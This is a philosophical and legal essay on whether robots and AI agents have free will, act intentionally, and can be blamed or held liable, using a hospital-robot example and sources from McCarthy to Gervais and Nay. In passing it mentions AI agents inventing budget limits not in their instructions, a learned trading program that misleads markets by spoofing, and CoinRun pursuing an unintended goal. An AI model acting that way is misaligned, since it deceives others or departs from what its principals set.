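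Unlike PERI, which can't question its program, a child can also question what her parents taught her. This makes no difference to an incompatibilist, because a child's rebellion has causes too, but it matters to many compatibilists and to ordinary judgments of blame. The more someone's upbringing resembled programming, as with a child soldier drilled from the age of six, the more readily we excuse what he does. So ordinary upbringing seems to differ from programming in a way that matters for moral agency. The comparison with upbringing fits a robot that learns and can revise what it has learned better than it fits PERI.

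### A little free will for a chess program

The computer scientist John McCarthy (2000) thought that useful robots would need free will and that engineers would have to design it into them. In his view free will comes in degrees, from none in a car to a lot in a human being. He thought a chess program has a minimal kind because it lists the available moves, scores each one and takes the best.

His account has an external and an introspective part. The external part is the set of results that an agent *P* can achieve in a situation *s*:

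Poss(*P*, *s*) = {*x* | Can(*P*, *x*, *s*)}.

McCarthy defines "can" by treating the world as a system of connected machines that send signals to one another. To find out what one machine can do, we disconnect its outgoing wires and supply the signals ourselves. The machine can bring about a result if some sequence of signals on those wires would produce it, even if the machine would never send that sequence.

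He illustrates this with a deterministic system of three machines that each store a number, starting at 0. At every tick, machine 2 adds to its number whatever machine 1 sends, plus twice whatever machine 3 sends. Machine 1 sends 2 at the first tick and 1 from then on, while machine 3 always sends 0. Machine 2 therefore goes from 0 to 2 at the first tick, and it will never be at 1 because its number never falls. But if machine 1 had sent 1 at the first tick, machine 2 would have gone to 1. So machine 1 can put machine 2 at 1, but won't. Machine 3 can't, because the signal from machine 1 already takes machine 2 past 1.

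By the same definition, PERI can drop the globe even when its program is certain to hold on, because the globe would drop if we disconnected the program from the gripper and sent the signal to open. But a switch stuck at "hold" could drop the globe in this sense too, since McCarthy's "can" depends on a machine's place in the system and not on what is inside it. Whether PERI has even as much free will as a chess program depends on whether its program compares holding with dropping or simply issues a command.

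The introspective part is the agent's knowledge of what it can achieve. Chess players call a position cramped when it offers few moves that aren't disastrous, and they try to cramp their opponents. To do this, a player has to consider the whole set of available moves as well as each one. McCarthy wanted robots to do the same, so that a robot could notice when it had too few options and arrange to have more next time. A hospital robot with this ability might charge its battery before the afternoon round so that it could still take the longer corridor.

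"Can" also has several senses, depending on where we disconnect the wires. If we disconnect them at a man's joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we disconnect them where nerve signals enter his muscles, he can't jump over a building but can ride a unicycle, even if he has never learned. In a still narrower sense, he can't dial the President's secret number because he doesn't know it. McCarthy thought it was a mistake to look for a single best sense.

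He explicitly leaves out credit and blame, so his account doesn't answer Bringsjord on moral agency. He is concerned with choices in a practical sense. He remarks that East Germany denied its citizens choices, though not the freedom that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

### One psychological state, two physical states

A chess player who can't tell which of two moves a program will make treats both as possible. McCarthy calls this a nondeterministic approximation, because the program's electronics determine the move and a sufficiently intelligent observer could work it out. List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, treats this kind of openness as more than an approximation, arguing that several actions can be possible for an agent even if only one future is physically possible.

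Suppose the hospital robot is in the pharmacy with medicine for room 12. It wants to get there quickly and believes both corridors are clear and equally long. When two routes are equal, its software chooses between them by checking whether the last digit of its clock is even or odd.

| Physical state | Psychological state | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| *p*₁: everything as described, clock even | *M*: wants to reach room 12 quickly, believes both corridors are equally good | It takes the east corridor |
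| *p*₂: everything as described, clock odd | *M*: the same | It takes the west corridor |

From *p*₁ only the east corridor is physically possible, and from *p*₂ only the west. But the robot is in the same psychological state in both cases, because *M* does not specify the state of the clock. On List's view, an action is possible for an agent if it is consistent with the agent's state as described at the agent's own level. Both corridors are consistent with *M*, so both are possible for the robot. The nurse's case has the same structure if many arrangements of neurons could realise her indecision between two rooms, some leading to room 9 and others to room 12.

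List uses the coarser description because our best theories of human behaviour are about people choosing between options, not particles. In the later paper on AI, List adds that lower-level deterministic processes are irrelevant once we have good reason to describe something as a choosing agent.

Almost 60% of the professional philosophers in a recent survey that List cites called themselves compatibilists, but not all compatibilists think freedom requires alternatives. Dennett used the example of Martin Luther, who reportedly said he could do no other when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church. Dennett still counted this as a free choice, a position close to Harry Frankfurt's. List replies that Luther could have given in but was not prepared to abandon his values. He also thinks a free agent can be quite predictable, since his friends know he'll order a non-alcoholic drink and the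 choice is still his.

### Whether the second possibility is real

Incompatibilists think the robot's second corridor is an option only because the description leaves something out. Similarly, the description "a coin under a hand" is consistent with both heads and tails, but the coin already has one side up. *Once more* (2019), a post against List on the blog Why Evolution Is True, remarks that the coarse description "somehow" gives the agent two possible decisions.

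Other critics try to show that the physical facts affect what the agent can do. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses an example called the atomic slit case to do this, and argues that List's position does not address the traditional problem. List said that critics could refute him by showing that physical determinism makes it impossible for the agent to do otherwise. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, claims to show this with a simple probabilistic model, using only assumptions to which List's approach is committed.

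The clock example roughly shows why probabilities matter here. If even and odd readings are equally common, the probability that the robot goes east is 0.5 given *M*, but 1 given *M* and an even reading. List has to say that only the 0.5 bears on what the robot can do. A patient waiting in the west corridor would find that hard to accept if an engineer had just read the clock and told her that the robot won't come her way.

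According to *No Easy Compatibilism*, compatibilists who keep the ability to do otherwise have usually had to deny either that the past is fixed or that the laws of nature are, and many philosophers find both denials unacceptable. List appears to avoid them. But if the clock is even, the robot could go west only if the clock had read differently, which would require a different past or different laws. This requirement still holds even though *M* omits it. In *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism*, Peck makes the related complaint that List wants to distance himself from a hypothetical notion of possibility, like the conditional one that Hobbes's successors proposed, but remains committed to it.

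List's best defence is probably that "possible" has no single meaning that suits every question. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, calls List's own version questionable but thinks philosophers underrate the general idea. The kind of possibility that determinism rules out may not be the kind that free will requires. McCarthy's man can dial the secret number in one sense but not in another, and both senses are equally real.

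Even if both corridors are open to the robot, its clock determines which one it takes, and the robot has no control over the clock. At the level of *M*, this looks like chance, so Bringsjord could repeat his complaint about the random element. List requires only that an agent's intentions control its actions, not that the agent control which intention it forms. If the robot forms the intention to go east, that intention does control the turn. Meeting List's requirement may be enough for ordinary purposes, since people also choose between equally good options without knowing why, but it doesn't give the robot the freedom that Bringsjord says PERI lacks.

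### Claims of free will in existing systems

List judges AI systems by three conditions: the system must be an intentional agent, it must sometimes have alternatives to choose from, and its intentional states must make the difference to what it does. A state makes the difference if the system would not have acted as it did without that state, and would have acted the same way with it in similar circumstances. The planning robot's goal passes both tests, because the robot would not go to room 12 if its goal were room 9, and it would still go to room 12 if a trolley stood a metre further along.

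List thinks that a system that meets the condition about agency will also meet the one about alternatives. Suppose someone asks why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping. An answer that treats the car as an agent has to treat stopping as one of the car's options. This step is doubtful, because a planner that compares two corridors needs a record of both, but it can make the comparison even if only one result is possible. On McCarthy's more modest account, a program that decides by reasoning should consider several actions possible because it has not yet computed which one it will take.

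To exclude simple machines, List withholds free will from any system that we can explain just as well without mentioning choice. This rules out the thermostat. It also rules out the chess computer, because a fixed rule that takes each position to the next describes it equally well. He admits in a note that if we need the program's objective to write down that rule, we may not have eliminated choice. In that case his view would be closer to McCarthy's.

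Which robots qualify depends on how strict the test is, and List has loosened it. In the first version of the paper, from late 2024, he asked whether it was "explanatorily indispensable" to view the system as a choosing agent. By March 2025 he asked only for good explanatory reasons to do so, and he kept that wording in August 2025. The planning robot probably fails the stricter test, since its engineer can explain every trip from the code. It might pass the milder one, because "it wants to get to room 12" explains many trips at once.

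Companies can pass the test too. Economists explain them as agents that choose between options, and List accepts that well-organised companies have free will in his sense. He also discusses Sven Nyholm's objection that machines act only in collaboration with the humans who start and supervise them. List answers that a system may have free will only while it is active, just as a hibernating animal's agency is dormant for a time.

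In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, the philosopher Frank Martela (2025) makes a bolder claim about systems that add memory, planning and the means to act to a language model. These systems can set their own goals, break them into plans and adjust their tactics to what happens. Drawing on List and Dennett, Martela holds that free will requires intentional agency, genuine alternatives and control over one's actions. He argues that the only viable way to explain either Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, or Spitenik, a hypothetical assassin drone, is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions.

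Martela calls this *functional free will*. He distinguishes it from *physical free will*, in which intentions would alter physical chains of cause and effect, and says his argument doesn't establish that the machines have the physical kind. So he isn't claiming that they are free at every level. His employer, Aalto University, announced the result under the title *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, which leaves out "functional" and makes the result sound more dramatic than it is.

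"Only viable" is too strong for Voyager. Its developers can trace much of what it does through its instructions, its stored memories and the model's text output, although they can't reduce the model itself to a short set of rules. Spitenik is weaker evidence, because a fictional drone has whatever abilities its inventor gives it. The Debrief reports that Martela thinks his approach applies broadly to other language models, although he examined only these two systems.

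Martela told ZME Science that if something meets all three conditions, we can't avoid concluding that it has free will. But an incompatibilist can agree that it is useful to describe Voyager as facing alternatives and still deny that it has any in the sense she cares about. The objections to List's second corridor also apply to Martela's argument, because it builds on List's theory.

Some writers doubt machine freedom for reasons unrelated to determinism. In *The cognitive capacity of free will*, Calì (2023) argues that only humans have free will and that AI can't reproduce it. List cites Keith Farnsworth, who thinks the main obstacle for today's robots is that they are not "Kantian wholes", roughly things whose parts produce and maintain one another, as an organism's do. A robot that met this condition would have to be very different from Voyager, however well Voyager plans.

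### Freedom within limits

DeBaets doesn't require a moral agent to be completely free, and describes limits as the condition of freedom rather than its negation. The nurse has to choose between rooms 9 and 12 because she can't be in both at once, and if she had no limits, she would have nothing to decide.

That is true of limits that leave several options. But an incompatibilist thinks that determinism leaves only one, and DeBaets doesn't argue against this, so Bringsjord could accept everything she says about limits. Her account is more useful for telling robots apart. She requires a moral agent to have some choice about which goods to pursue and how to pursue them. The agent must also be able to act when its rules conflict, and to set them aside when the situation requires it. These conditions make somewhat more specific Sullins's requirement that a robot's free will be comparable to that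 of the people it deals with.

Suppose a hospital robot has one rule that medicine must arrive on time and another that it must not enter a room during an examination. A doctor is still examining a patient when the patient's medicine is due. If the robot stops in the corridor because its rules conflict, it fails DeBaets's requirement. A robot that weighed the delay against the intrusion and found a nurse to take the medicine in would come much closer to meeting it, even if an engineer could later show that, given its program and sensor readings, it could not have done anything else.

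## Whether the loose sense is enough for action, blame and law

Suppose the hospital robot has to deliver a dose to room 12 by three o'clock, and an elderly patient is leaning on the far side of a swing door on its route. The robot detects him. Its software predicts that opening the door will knock him over and compares this with the delay of taking another route. The robot then pushes the door open, and the patient falls and breaks his hip.

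The robot pushed the door intentionally under the operational version of the loose sense, and probably under the ascriptive version too, since most people on the ward would say it was trying to be on time. Whether that is enough depends on why someone is asking. The engineer has to prevent another fall, the patient's daughter wants to know whether the robot itself did wrong, and a court may have to decide who is liable.

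### The argument that behaviour is enough

Sullins gives only a brief defence of his claim that the loose sense is enough for moral agency. The first premise below is his own, and one can reconstruct the rest as follows:

1. Nobody can prove that another human being acts intentionally in the strict sense.
2. People still treat one another as acting intentionally, because they have to explain one another's behaviour by intentions.
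3. So behaviour of this kind is reason enough to treat something as acting intentionally, even without proof.
4. Some robots behave in this way, or will.
5. So people should treat those robots as acting intentionally.

The first premise is true if proof requires certainty, but few beliefs can be proved in that sense. The second leaves out much of the evidence that people have about one another. A nurse who sees a colleague walk round a trolley knows that the colleague has a brain and a childhood much like her own, and she knows from her own case what it is to walk round something on purpose. She has no such evidence about the robot. Sullins could answer that requiring this evidence is unfair to any agent built differently from us, and perhaps it is, but the nurse would still lack it.

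The third premise blurs the difference between an intention and the evidence for it. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) quotes the judge in an English murder trial, who told the jurors that they couldn't take off the top of a man's head to see his intent. They had to go by what he did and said, and by the circumstances. The jurors had to establish his intention, using his behaviour as evidence. If a defendant turned out to have been sleepwalking, the same behaviour would no longer show that he had meant to kill.

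At most, then, the argument justifies believing that a robot acts intentionally until we learn otherwise. Sullins wants the more radical conclusion that its actions count even if they are not really intentional. For that he needs the further premise that moral judgments should depend only on what the parties can observe of one another. Floridi's example of the two carers relies on much the same premise, and both arguments face the objection that an agent's actual state of mind may matter morally. The difficulty of proving what is in other people's minds is no reason to accept the premise.

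### A comparable level of intention

Sullins also requires that all the agents have a comparable level of "personal intentionality and free will" at the level where they interact. If this means real intentionality, the robot would need intentions in the strict sense, because the patient has them. Sullins would then have had no reason to say, one sentence earlier, that the robot's actions need not really be intentional.

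The condition makes more sense if the robot only has to *appear* comparable. How much intention it must show then depends on the interaction. When a patient takes a cup of tablets from the robot's tray, neither of them shows much intention, so the robot matches the patient. Two laundry carts that give way to each other at a junction also match exactly.

A long conversation is more demanding. The patient can ask why the robot was late, object to its answer, and persuade it to visit room 9 first tomorrow. The robot would have to give the reason it actually acted on, stick to its plans, and revise them when it hears a good objection. These are roughly the conditions that Davidson and Bratman set for human action, in a form that an observer can check. So the parity condition restores the part of the strict sense that shows in behaviour, but not the requirement that the robot's states be about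 something for the robot itself.

Even on this reading, the condition has odd results. The robot might be comparable to a two-year-old visitor but not to the child's mother, so its status could change when she walked in. A nurse looking after an unconscious patient is a moral agent, although the two are not comparable.

Parity is therefore more plausible as a rule about when to treat a machine as an equal than as a condition on moral agency. Sullins partly uses it that way. He says people would need a good reason to destroy a less capable robot but would not have to treat it as a moral equal. He also says a robot caregiver with the full set of abilities is not yet available, although he thinks today's modest robots are moral agents "of a sort" at some levels of abstraction.

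### What the engineer needs

The loose sense is nearly always enough for the engineer. Once she knows that the robot pushed the door to be on time, she can predict that it will push the door again tomorrow and would go another way if someone locked it. She doesn't need to know whether anything in its memory is about the patient for the robot itself.

The loose sense misleads people when they expect a robot to have the rest of human psychology too. A nurse who had knocked a patient over would be horrified, and careful at every door from then on. Unless the robot's software learns from the accident or someone changes it, the robot will knock the same patient over again in the same situation. An observer can also ascribe the wrong goal. The CoinRun program, for example, seemed to be pursuing the coin until the experimenters moved it.

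Explanations have a similar limit. "It wanted to be on time" explains why the robot pushed the door instead of waiting, but not why it gave so little weight to the fall. Suppose the planner adds up penalties, and someone at the manufacturer set the penalty at 5 for a fall and 8 for a late dose. Calling the robot callous would hide the fact that a person chose those numbers.

Engineers can design from the operational version, which requires a goal, a planner, reflexes, and commitments the robot can set aside at the right moment. Gomez and colleagues found that explicit intentions made their robots more reliable. But a robot can fully meet this standard and still do harm. The robot at the door kept to its goal and arrived on time, so an engineer who tested only for that would have passed it.

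### The makers' intentions

The daughter's question about the robot is harder. Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), argues that computers matter morally but can never be moral agents by themselves. She takes five conditions from the standard philosophical account of action:

1. the agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an "intending to act";
2. the agent's body does something;
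3. the mental states cause what the body does;
4. this has an effect on the outside world;
5. the effect falls on someone whom it can harm or help.

The robot at the door meets the last four, at least if we can speak of internal states instead of mental ones. Johnson thinks no computer meets the first. She says computers have no mental states, and even if we called their states mental, they would lack an intending to act, because that comes from an agent's freedom. She imagines that John and Jack both believe Mary is about to do something reprehensible, both want to stop her and both see a gun. John shoots her and Jack does not. Their beliefs and desires are identical, but John freely formed an intending to act and Jack did not.

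In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon objects that this assumes a controversial view of free will, that people are free only because the world is not deterministic. A compatibilist would look for another difference between the two men, such as Jack's fear of prison, and could look for the same kind of difference between two robots.

Johnson concedes that human freedom is somewhat mysterious. She also allows that some computers may not be deterministic, but says we can't know whether they are free in the way that people are. That is a reason to be unsure whether machines can be moral agents, but it gives little support to her conclusion that they never can be.

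Her other argument, which doesn't depend on freedom, is that the robot didn't act alone. She accepts that computers have a kind of intentionality, because their designers have set them up to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. This is close to the operational version, though it doesn't require planning, so she could agree that the robot pushed the door intentionally in the loose sense. But she thinks a machine's intentionality always works together with that of its designer and user.

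Johnson's example is a landmine that kills a child years after soldiers laid it. Nobody is controlling the mine when it explodes, and neither the soldiers nor the designers meant to kill that child. Yet their intentions explain why the mine was in the field and why it exploded. Johnson thinks the same is true of a program that learns, because its programmers arranged how it learns. She therefore thinks levels of abstraction that leave out the people around a machine are irrelevant to whether it is a moral agent.

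This is convincing about the landmine, and it rightly draws attention to whoever set the cost of a fall at 5. However, a designer's share in an action doesn't prove that the machine has none. Sullins compares robots with guide dogs, which people breed and train for a purpose and which we praise along with their trainers. He suggests two reasons for praising the dog. The first is that anything that performs its function well has the same moral value as the actions it makes possible, but then a good stretcher would deserve praise too. The second, that a dog has wants and a well-being of its own, is a better reason, but it applies to a robot only if the robot has them too.

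Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, allows that machines may choose their actions, but excuses them because their designers determined in advance the beliefs and desires behind those choices. This reasoning fits the costs in the robot's planner, but not the robot's belief, if it has one, that a man was behind the door, because that came from its camera.

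### Whether to drop autonomy

Tollon thinks the debate would be clearer without the word "autonomy", which Sullins uses in the engineering sense for his first condition. Tollon argues that the label doesn't fit the way people develop these systems. Engineers prepare a system, let it run, take it back when it meets an error, repair it and run it again. Its intelligence comes from the whole cycle, so it is not independent of human control at the level of design. He also objects that the moral sense of the word brings the unsolved problem of free will into the discussion.

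Tollon also describes a military drone that flies itself to a location that a person programmed before take-off. There are civilians there instead of terrorists. The drone was autonomous from the moment it took off, but Tollon says we wouldn't hold it responsible, because the error was human.

The drone example shows that engineering autonomy is not sufficient for responsibility. Sullins agrees, so he adds two further conditions. Showing that autonomy is unnecessary would require an example of a moral agent that someone else was steering. But if a technician had driven the hospital robot into the door with a joystick, nobody would ask whether the robot had done wrong.

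The point about repairs is also weaker than it looks, since hospitals retrain nurses without concluding that they never work independently. Tollon mentions other ways to understand autonomy, such as the ability to act according to one's aims, but leaves it to others to develop one. Until someone does, it seems sensible to keep the requirement that nobody else was in control, whatever we call it.

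### Agents that feel nothing

Himma argues that a moral agent must be able to choose its actions freely, which at the very least means being their direct cause, and must know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong requires having concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic moral principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly to clear cases. For example, a moral agent must be able to see that the rule against causing harm applies to pointing a loaded gun at someone's head.

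A robot with a good language model might display much of this in conversation. But Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that both capacities require consciousness. He also thinks it irrational to praise or punish anything that can't have conscious states such as pride and shame.

One reply is that people also punish to change behaviour, and an engineer can change a robot's behaviour by retraining it, though that seems closer to repair than to punishment. A better reply is that doing wrong is different from deserving blame. In Kneer and Stuart's experiment, participants judged what the robots did to be wrong even when they put little blame on the robot. If shame matters only for blame, a robot without it could still do something wrong and do it intentionally.

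Véliz (2021) objects in *Moral zombies* that a being without feelings can't understand morality. Philosophers of mind use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but experiences nothing. She regards algorithms as a functional kind of moral zombie. She argues that one must know pain from experience to understand what it means to inflict it. In her view, an algorithm's values are at most items on a list, perhaps ranked by number. She concludes that something that can't feel can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons.

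The robot at the door illustrates her point. If the manufacturer had set the penalty for a fall at 50 instead of 5, the patient's hip would not have broken, but the robot would not understand any better what a broken hip means to a patient.

*Are current AIs moral agents?* rejects the argument, holding that moral agency does not necessarily require sentience. But it reaches the same verdict on current systems by arguing that they can't bear responsibility on any of three major accounts of responsibility. Ordinary cases also count somewhat against Véliz's view. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone understands why it is wrong to leave a patient in agony with one, and after a long night she may do the right thing while feeling nothing for him.

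Véliz can answer that the doctor has at least felt other pains. It is much less clear whether a being that had never felt anything could learn what pain means from descriptions and people's reactions to it. This question resembles the dispute over whether a language model's words are about anything for the model. Either way, her argument concerns moral reasons, and a robot that can't act for those might still intend to reach room 12.

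### HAL's guilt and Arkin's complaint

Dennett's "When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?" discusses HAL, the ship's computer that kills members of its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. According to Sullins, Dennett thinks a machine like HAL could count as a murderer because it has *mens rea*, the guilty mind that criminal law requires. *Mens rea* can consist of a purpose, a belief, or negligence, which is not a mental state. For Dennett, HAL would be morally culpable only if it also had beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires.

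The robot at the door had a purpose and something like a belief that the patient would fall. But it has no attitude towards its own priorities, and can't wish it cared less about punctuality. So on Dennett's account it might have a simple guilty mind without being morally culpable. That seems about right, because it is hard to blame an agent for acting on a desire it can't question.

Arkin makes a more practical complaint, that treating robots as moral agents needlessly complicates assigning responsibility. The manufacturer could exploit that complication, for example by telling the daughter that the robot had made its own decision.

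Sullins replies that we won't meet machines that are our moral equals for some time, but that we should watch for them and grant them that status as soon as they deserve it. In the meantime, he says, robots that are partly capable of moral decisions will raise difficult problems, especially in police work and war. He would treat them like trained guard dogs. In his view, the most important moral question is whether to own and use such a robot, and most of the praise or blame belongs to its owners and operators. This concedes most of what Arkin wants, at least for today's robots, because the daughter would still direct her complaint at the hospital and the manufacturer.

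### Crimes that require an intention

To convict someone of a serious crime, prosecutors usually have to prove both a forbidden act and a guilty mind. Ashton ranks the states of mind that courts recognise, mainly in English and American law. *Direct intent* comes first and means aiming at the result. *Oblique intent* comes second and means aiming at something else while being virtually certain that the result will follow. *Recklessness* means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, and *negligence* means failing to notice a risk one should have noticed.

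A robot is not a legal person, so it can't commit a crime. If the hospital's manager had used it to injure the patient, he would be guilty, just as if he had used any other tool. But suppose the robot had learned from experience that pushing doors saves time, and nobody had expected this. Prosecutors could not charge the manager as an accessory, because the robot has committed no crime for him to be an accessory to.

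Some conduct is an offence only because of the intention behind it. In financial markets, *spoofing* means placing an order that one intends to cancel, so as to mislead others about supply or demand. An honest trader who changes her mind may place and cancel the same order. If a trading program learns by itself to place and cancel orders in a way that misleads others, and programs can't have intentions, then there is no spoofing for a regulator to punish.

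Ashton points to a similar problem in American constitutional law. In *Washington v. Davis*, the Supreme Court held that a law with a racially discriminatory effect is unconstitutional only if someone adopted it in order to discriminate. If courts applied the same test to an algorithm's decisions, a challenge might fail before anyone examined the algorithm's effects.

Courts have sometimes looked to the programmer for the state of mind that a program lacks. In *Quoine v B2C2*, Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 on cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate after Quoine's software failed. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 knew, or should have known, that the price was a mistake. The programs were deterministic, so the court considered what B2C2's programmer had known and intended when he wrote his program, months earlier. Nobody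 could show that he had designed it to exploit such mistakes, so the contracts stood. This approach would be harder to apply to a robot that had learned its behaviour after the programmer finished work.

### Ashton's definitions of intent

Ashton proposes definitions of intent that would let a court or a designer examine the algorithm itself. An agent directly intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe or infer the result, estimated that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. It also directly intends any step necessary to reach its aim. It obliquely intends a side effect if it estimates that the side effect is almost certain to follow from its action or from the result it aims at. These definitions don't mention consciousness or require the agent's states to mean anything to the agent itself, so a robot could meet them in the loose sense.

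The definitions seem to give sensible results for the accident at the door:

| Result | Kind of intent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The medicine arrives by three | Direct | This is the robot's aim |
| The door opens | Direct, as a means | The robot would be late if it went another way |
| The patient falls | Oblique | The robot's own software predicts the fall if the door opens |

Now suppose the door is stiff and opens only one time in ten. The push then has only a one in ten chance of knocking the patient over. But if the door opens, the fall is practically inevitable, so the robot still obliquely intends it. Ashton makes this point with the example of a man who puts an unreliable bomb on a plane for the insurance money. The bomb probably won't explode, but the man knows that if it does, everyone on board will die.

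Ward and colleagues' causal test would instead class the fall as an unintended side effect, because the robot would still push the door if the patient were going to fall anyway. That classification is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know the robot's goal. The test would be far too lenient in a criminal court, because it would also clear the bomber of intending the passengers' deaths.

One clause in Ashton's definition of direct intent is too broad. If an agent has no explicit aim, he counts a result as its aim whenever another action would foreseeably have been less likely to cause it. By this test the robot directly intended the fall, because going the other way would have made it less likely, and no results are left to count as obliquely intended. The clause would also cover a collision on the drive to work, since the driver could foreseeably have avoided the risk by staying at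 home. Ashton defends the clause as a description of how courts infer intent from conduct, but he admits that using it as a safety rule might produce a self-driving car that never leaves the garage.

The definitions also depend on the agent's own estimates. This is partly an advantage, because an expert can inspect a program's predictions far more easily than a defendant's thoughts. But some learning programs never explicitly predict the results of their actions. A robot that had learned only that pushing doors leads to reward might not foresee the fall, and so by these definitions would not have intended it. A manufacturer could then protect itself by building robots that foresee less.

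Ashton notices another strange consequence. An agent has *ulterior intent* if it is now committed to doing something later should certain circumstances arise. A robot with fixed software is committed in this way to everything it would ever do. He suggests that, under English law on attempted crimes, a robot that would commit a crime in some future situation might already be committing one when its owner first switches it on.

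### Judging conduct instead

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, say that current AI programs don't have intentions the way humans do, and that this should not protect the people who use them from liability. They would avoid searching for a state of mind. Courts that can't examine a person's mind can already ascribe an intention regardless of what the person actually intended, or compare the person's conduct with that of a reasonable person.

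Ayres and Balkin recommend both for AI. Courts should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where an offence or a claim would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness in a human, the people who design, maintain and use the program should have to act reasonably. The daughter's lawyer would then ask whether a reasonable manufacturer would have set the penalty for a fall at 5, and whether a reasonable hospital would have sent the robot through swing doors. She would not need to know what the robot predicted. Nor could the manufacturer defend itself by showing that the robot foresaw nothing, because a careful manufacturer would have thought of people behind doors.

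They justify treating humans differently on the grounds that intent requirements protect people's liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that someone accused of making online threats understood that the messages would frighten someone. Otherwise, people might censor themselves for fear of breaking the law by accident. A program has no liberty to protect and can't censor itself out of fear.

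One of Ayres and Balkin's examples is a language model that lists crimes a real person never committed. American law requires public figures who sue for defamation to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A language model can't be in either state of mind, so they would treat it as a defectively designed product and ask whether its designers took reasonable care. They point to a bill that two US senators introduced in December 2023. It would remove the need to prove a guilty state of mind for certain breaches of securities law and make people liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breaches.

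The proposal works best when the question is who should pay, as in its two main applications, defamation and copyright. It works less well for punishment. If a robot kills someone, a rule that replaces intent with reasonable care could make a careless engineer liable for a crime that otherwise requires purpose. Ashton at least tries to distinguish a program that aimed at a death from one that caused it by accident, and an owner who knew of the aim would be much more to blame.

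The standard of care also depends on which harms people can foresee. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that responsibility would be misplaced if developers could excuse a harm as unforeseeable because the AI system caused it in a new or obscure way. In the accident at the door, harm was foreseeable because heavy machines and frail patients share a corridor, even if nobody foresaw how the robot would learn to push doors.

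Ashton's definitions may be more useful before any harm occurs. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) warn that AI agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them, and want designers to build agents that obey the law. An agent can't obey the rule against spoofing unless it can check whether its plan to place an order already includes cancelling it. That check requires a definition of intent that the agent can apply to its own plans, which a standard for judging its manufacturer doesn't provide.

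### Contracts and punishment

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law has always used intent to assign responsibility, not simply to describe someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man said that his agreement to sell his farm was a joke, but the court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. American statutes also recognise contracts between "electronic agents" that no person has reviewed, and the intention comes from the decision to use the system. The loose sense is therefore enough for contracts, provided that the contract binds a person or company.

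They conclude that the law has never required "original" intent, the kind Searle said programs lack. This is true of how courts treat companies, but it may show less about robots than they think, because a company's intent derives from employees who have intentions of their own. Ashton acknowledges the objection that corporate crime may be possible only because companies consist of people.

Gervais and Nay report two experiments to show that AI agents can behave in ways from which courts infer intent. In the first, an agent had to build a small web server despite faults such as missing software and corrupted files. In fifty trials it sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the second, two agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times. They reached agreement every time, and they invented budget limits that were not in their instructions.

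The persistence is good evidence of goal-directed behaviour in the loose sense, at least for this task. It is weaker evidence of intent in court, where persistence helps to rule out accident in a being we already believe can intend things. Gervais and Nay also say that an AI program, Claude Code, set up the experiments, ran them and made the first evaluation with little human guidance, so an independent replication would be useful.

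People outside philosophy now also describe software by its motives. In an investigation published in August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the conduct of a group of software agents partly by what had motivated them. Gervais and Nay find similar language in legal pleadings and regulations, even where everyone involved agrees that machines are not conscious.

Some scholars would go further and make AI agents legal persons. Shruti Rajagopalan, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that this is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have been legal persons, but they have acted through human officeholders whom courts can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such person behind it, and giving it legal status would not create one. Gervais and Nay also oppose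 personhood, because existing rules about employers and agents let courts hold people responsible for what a system does. In a wrongful-death case against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, the plaintiff relied on the company's design choices and the harms it could have foreseen.

Criminal law is the hardest case for Gervais and Nay, because punishment expresses moral blame and they don't think a machine can be blameworthy. They would look instead at the decision to use the system. The hospital manager may not have known before the accident that the robot would push a door against a patient, but he knows afterwards. If he sends it back along the same route unchanged, a prosecutor could argue that he consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, which is how the US Model Penal Code defines recklessness. If he avoids testing the robot so that he won't find out what else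 it does, a court may treat this deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In either case the charge depends on the manager's state of mind, so the court doesn't have to decide whether the robot had one.
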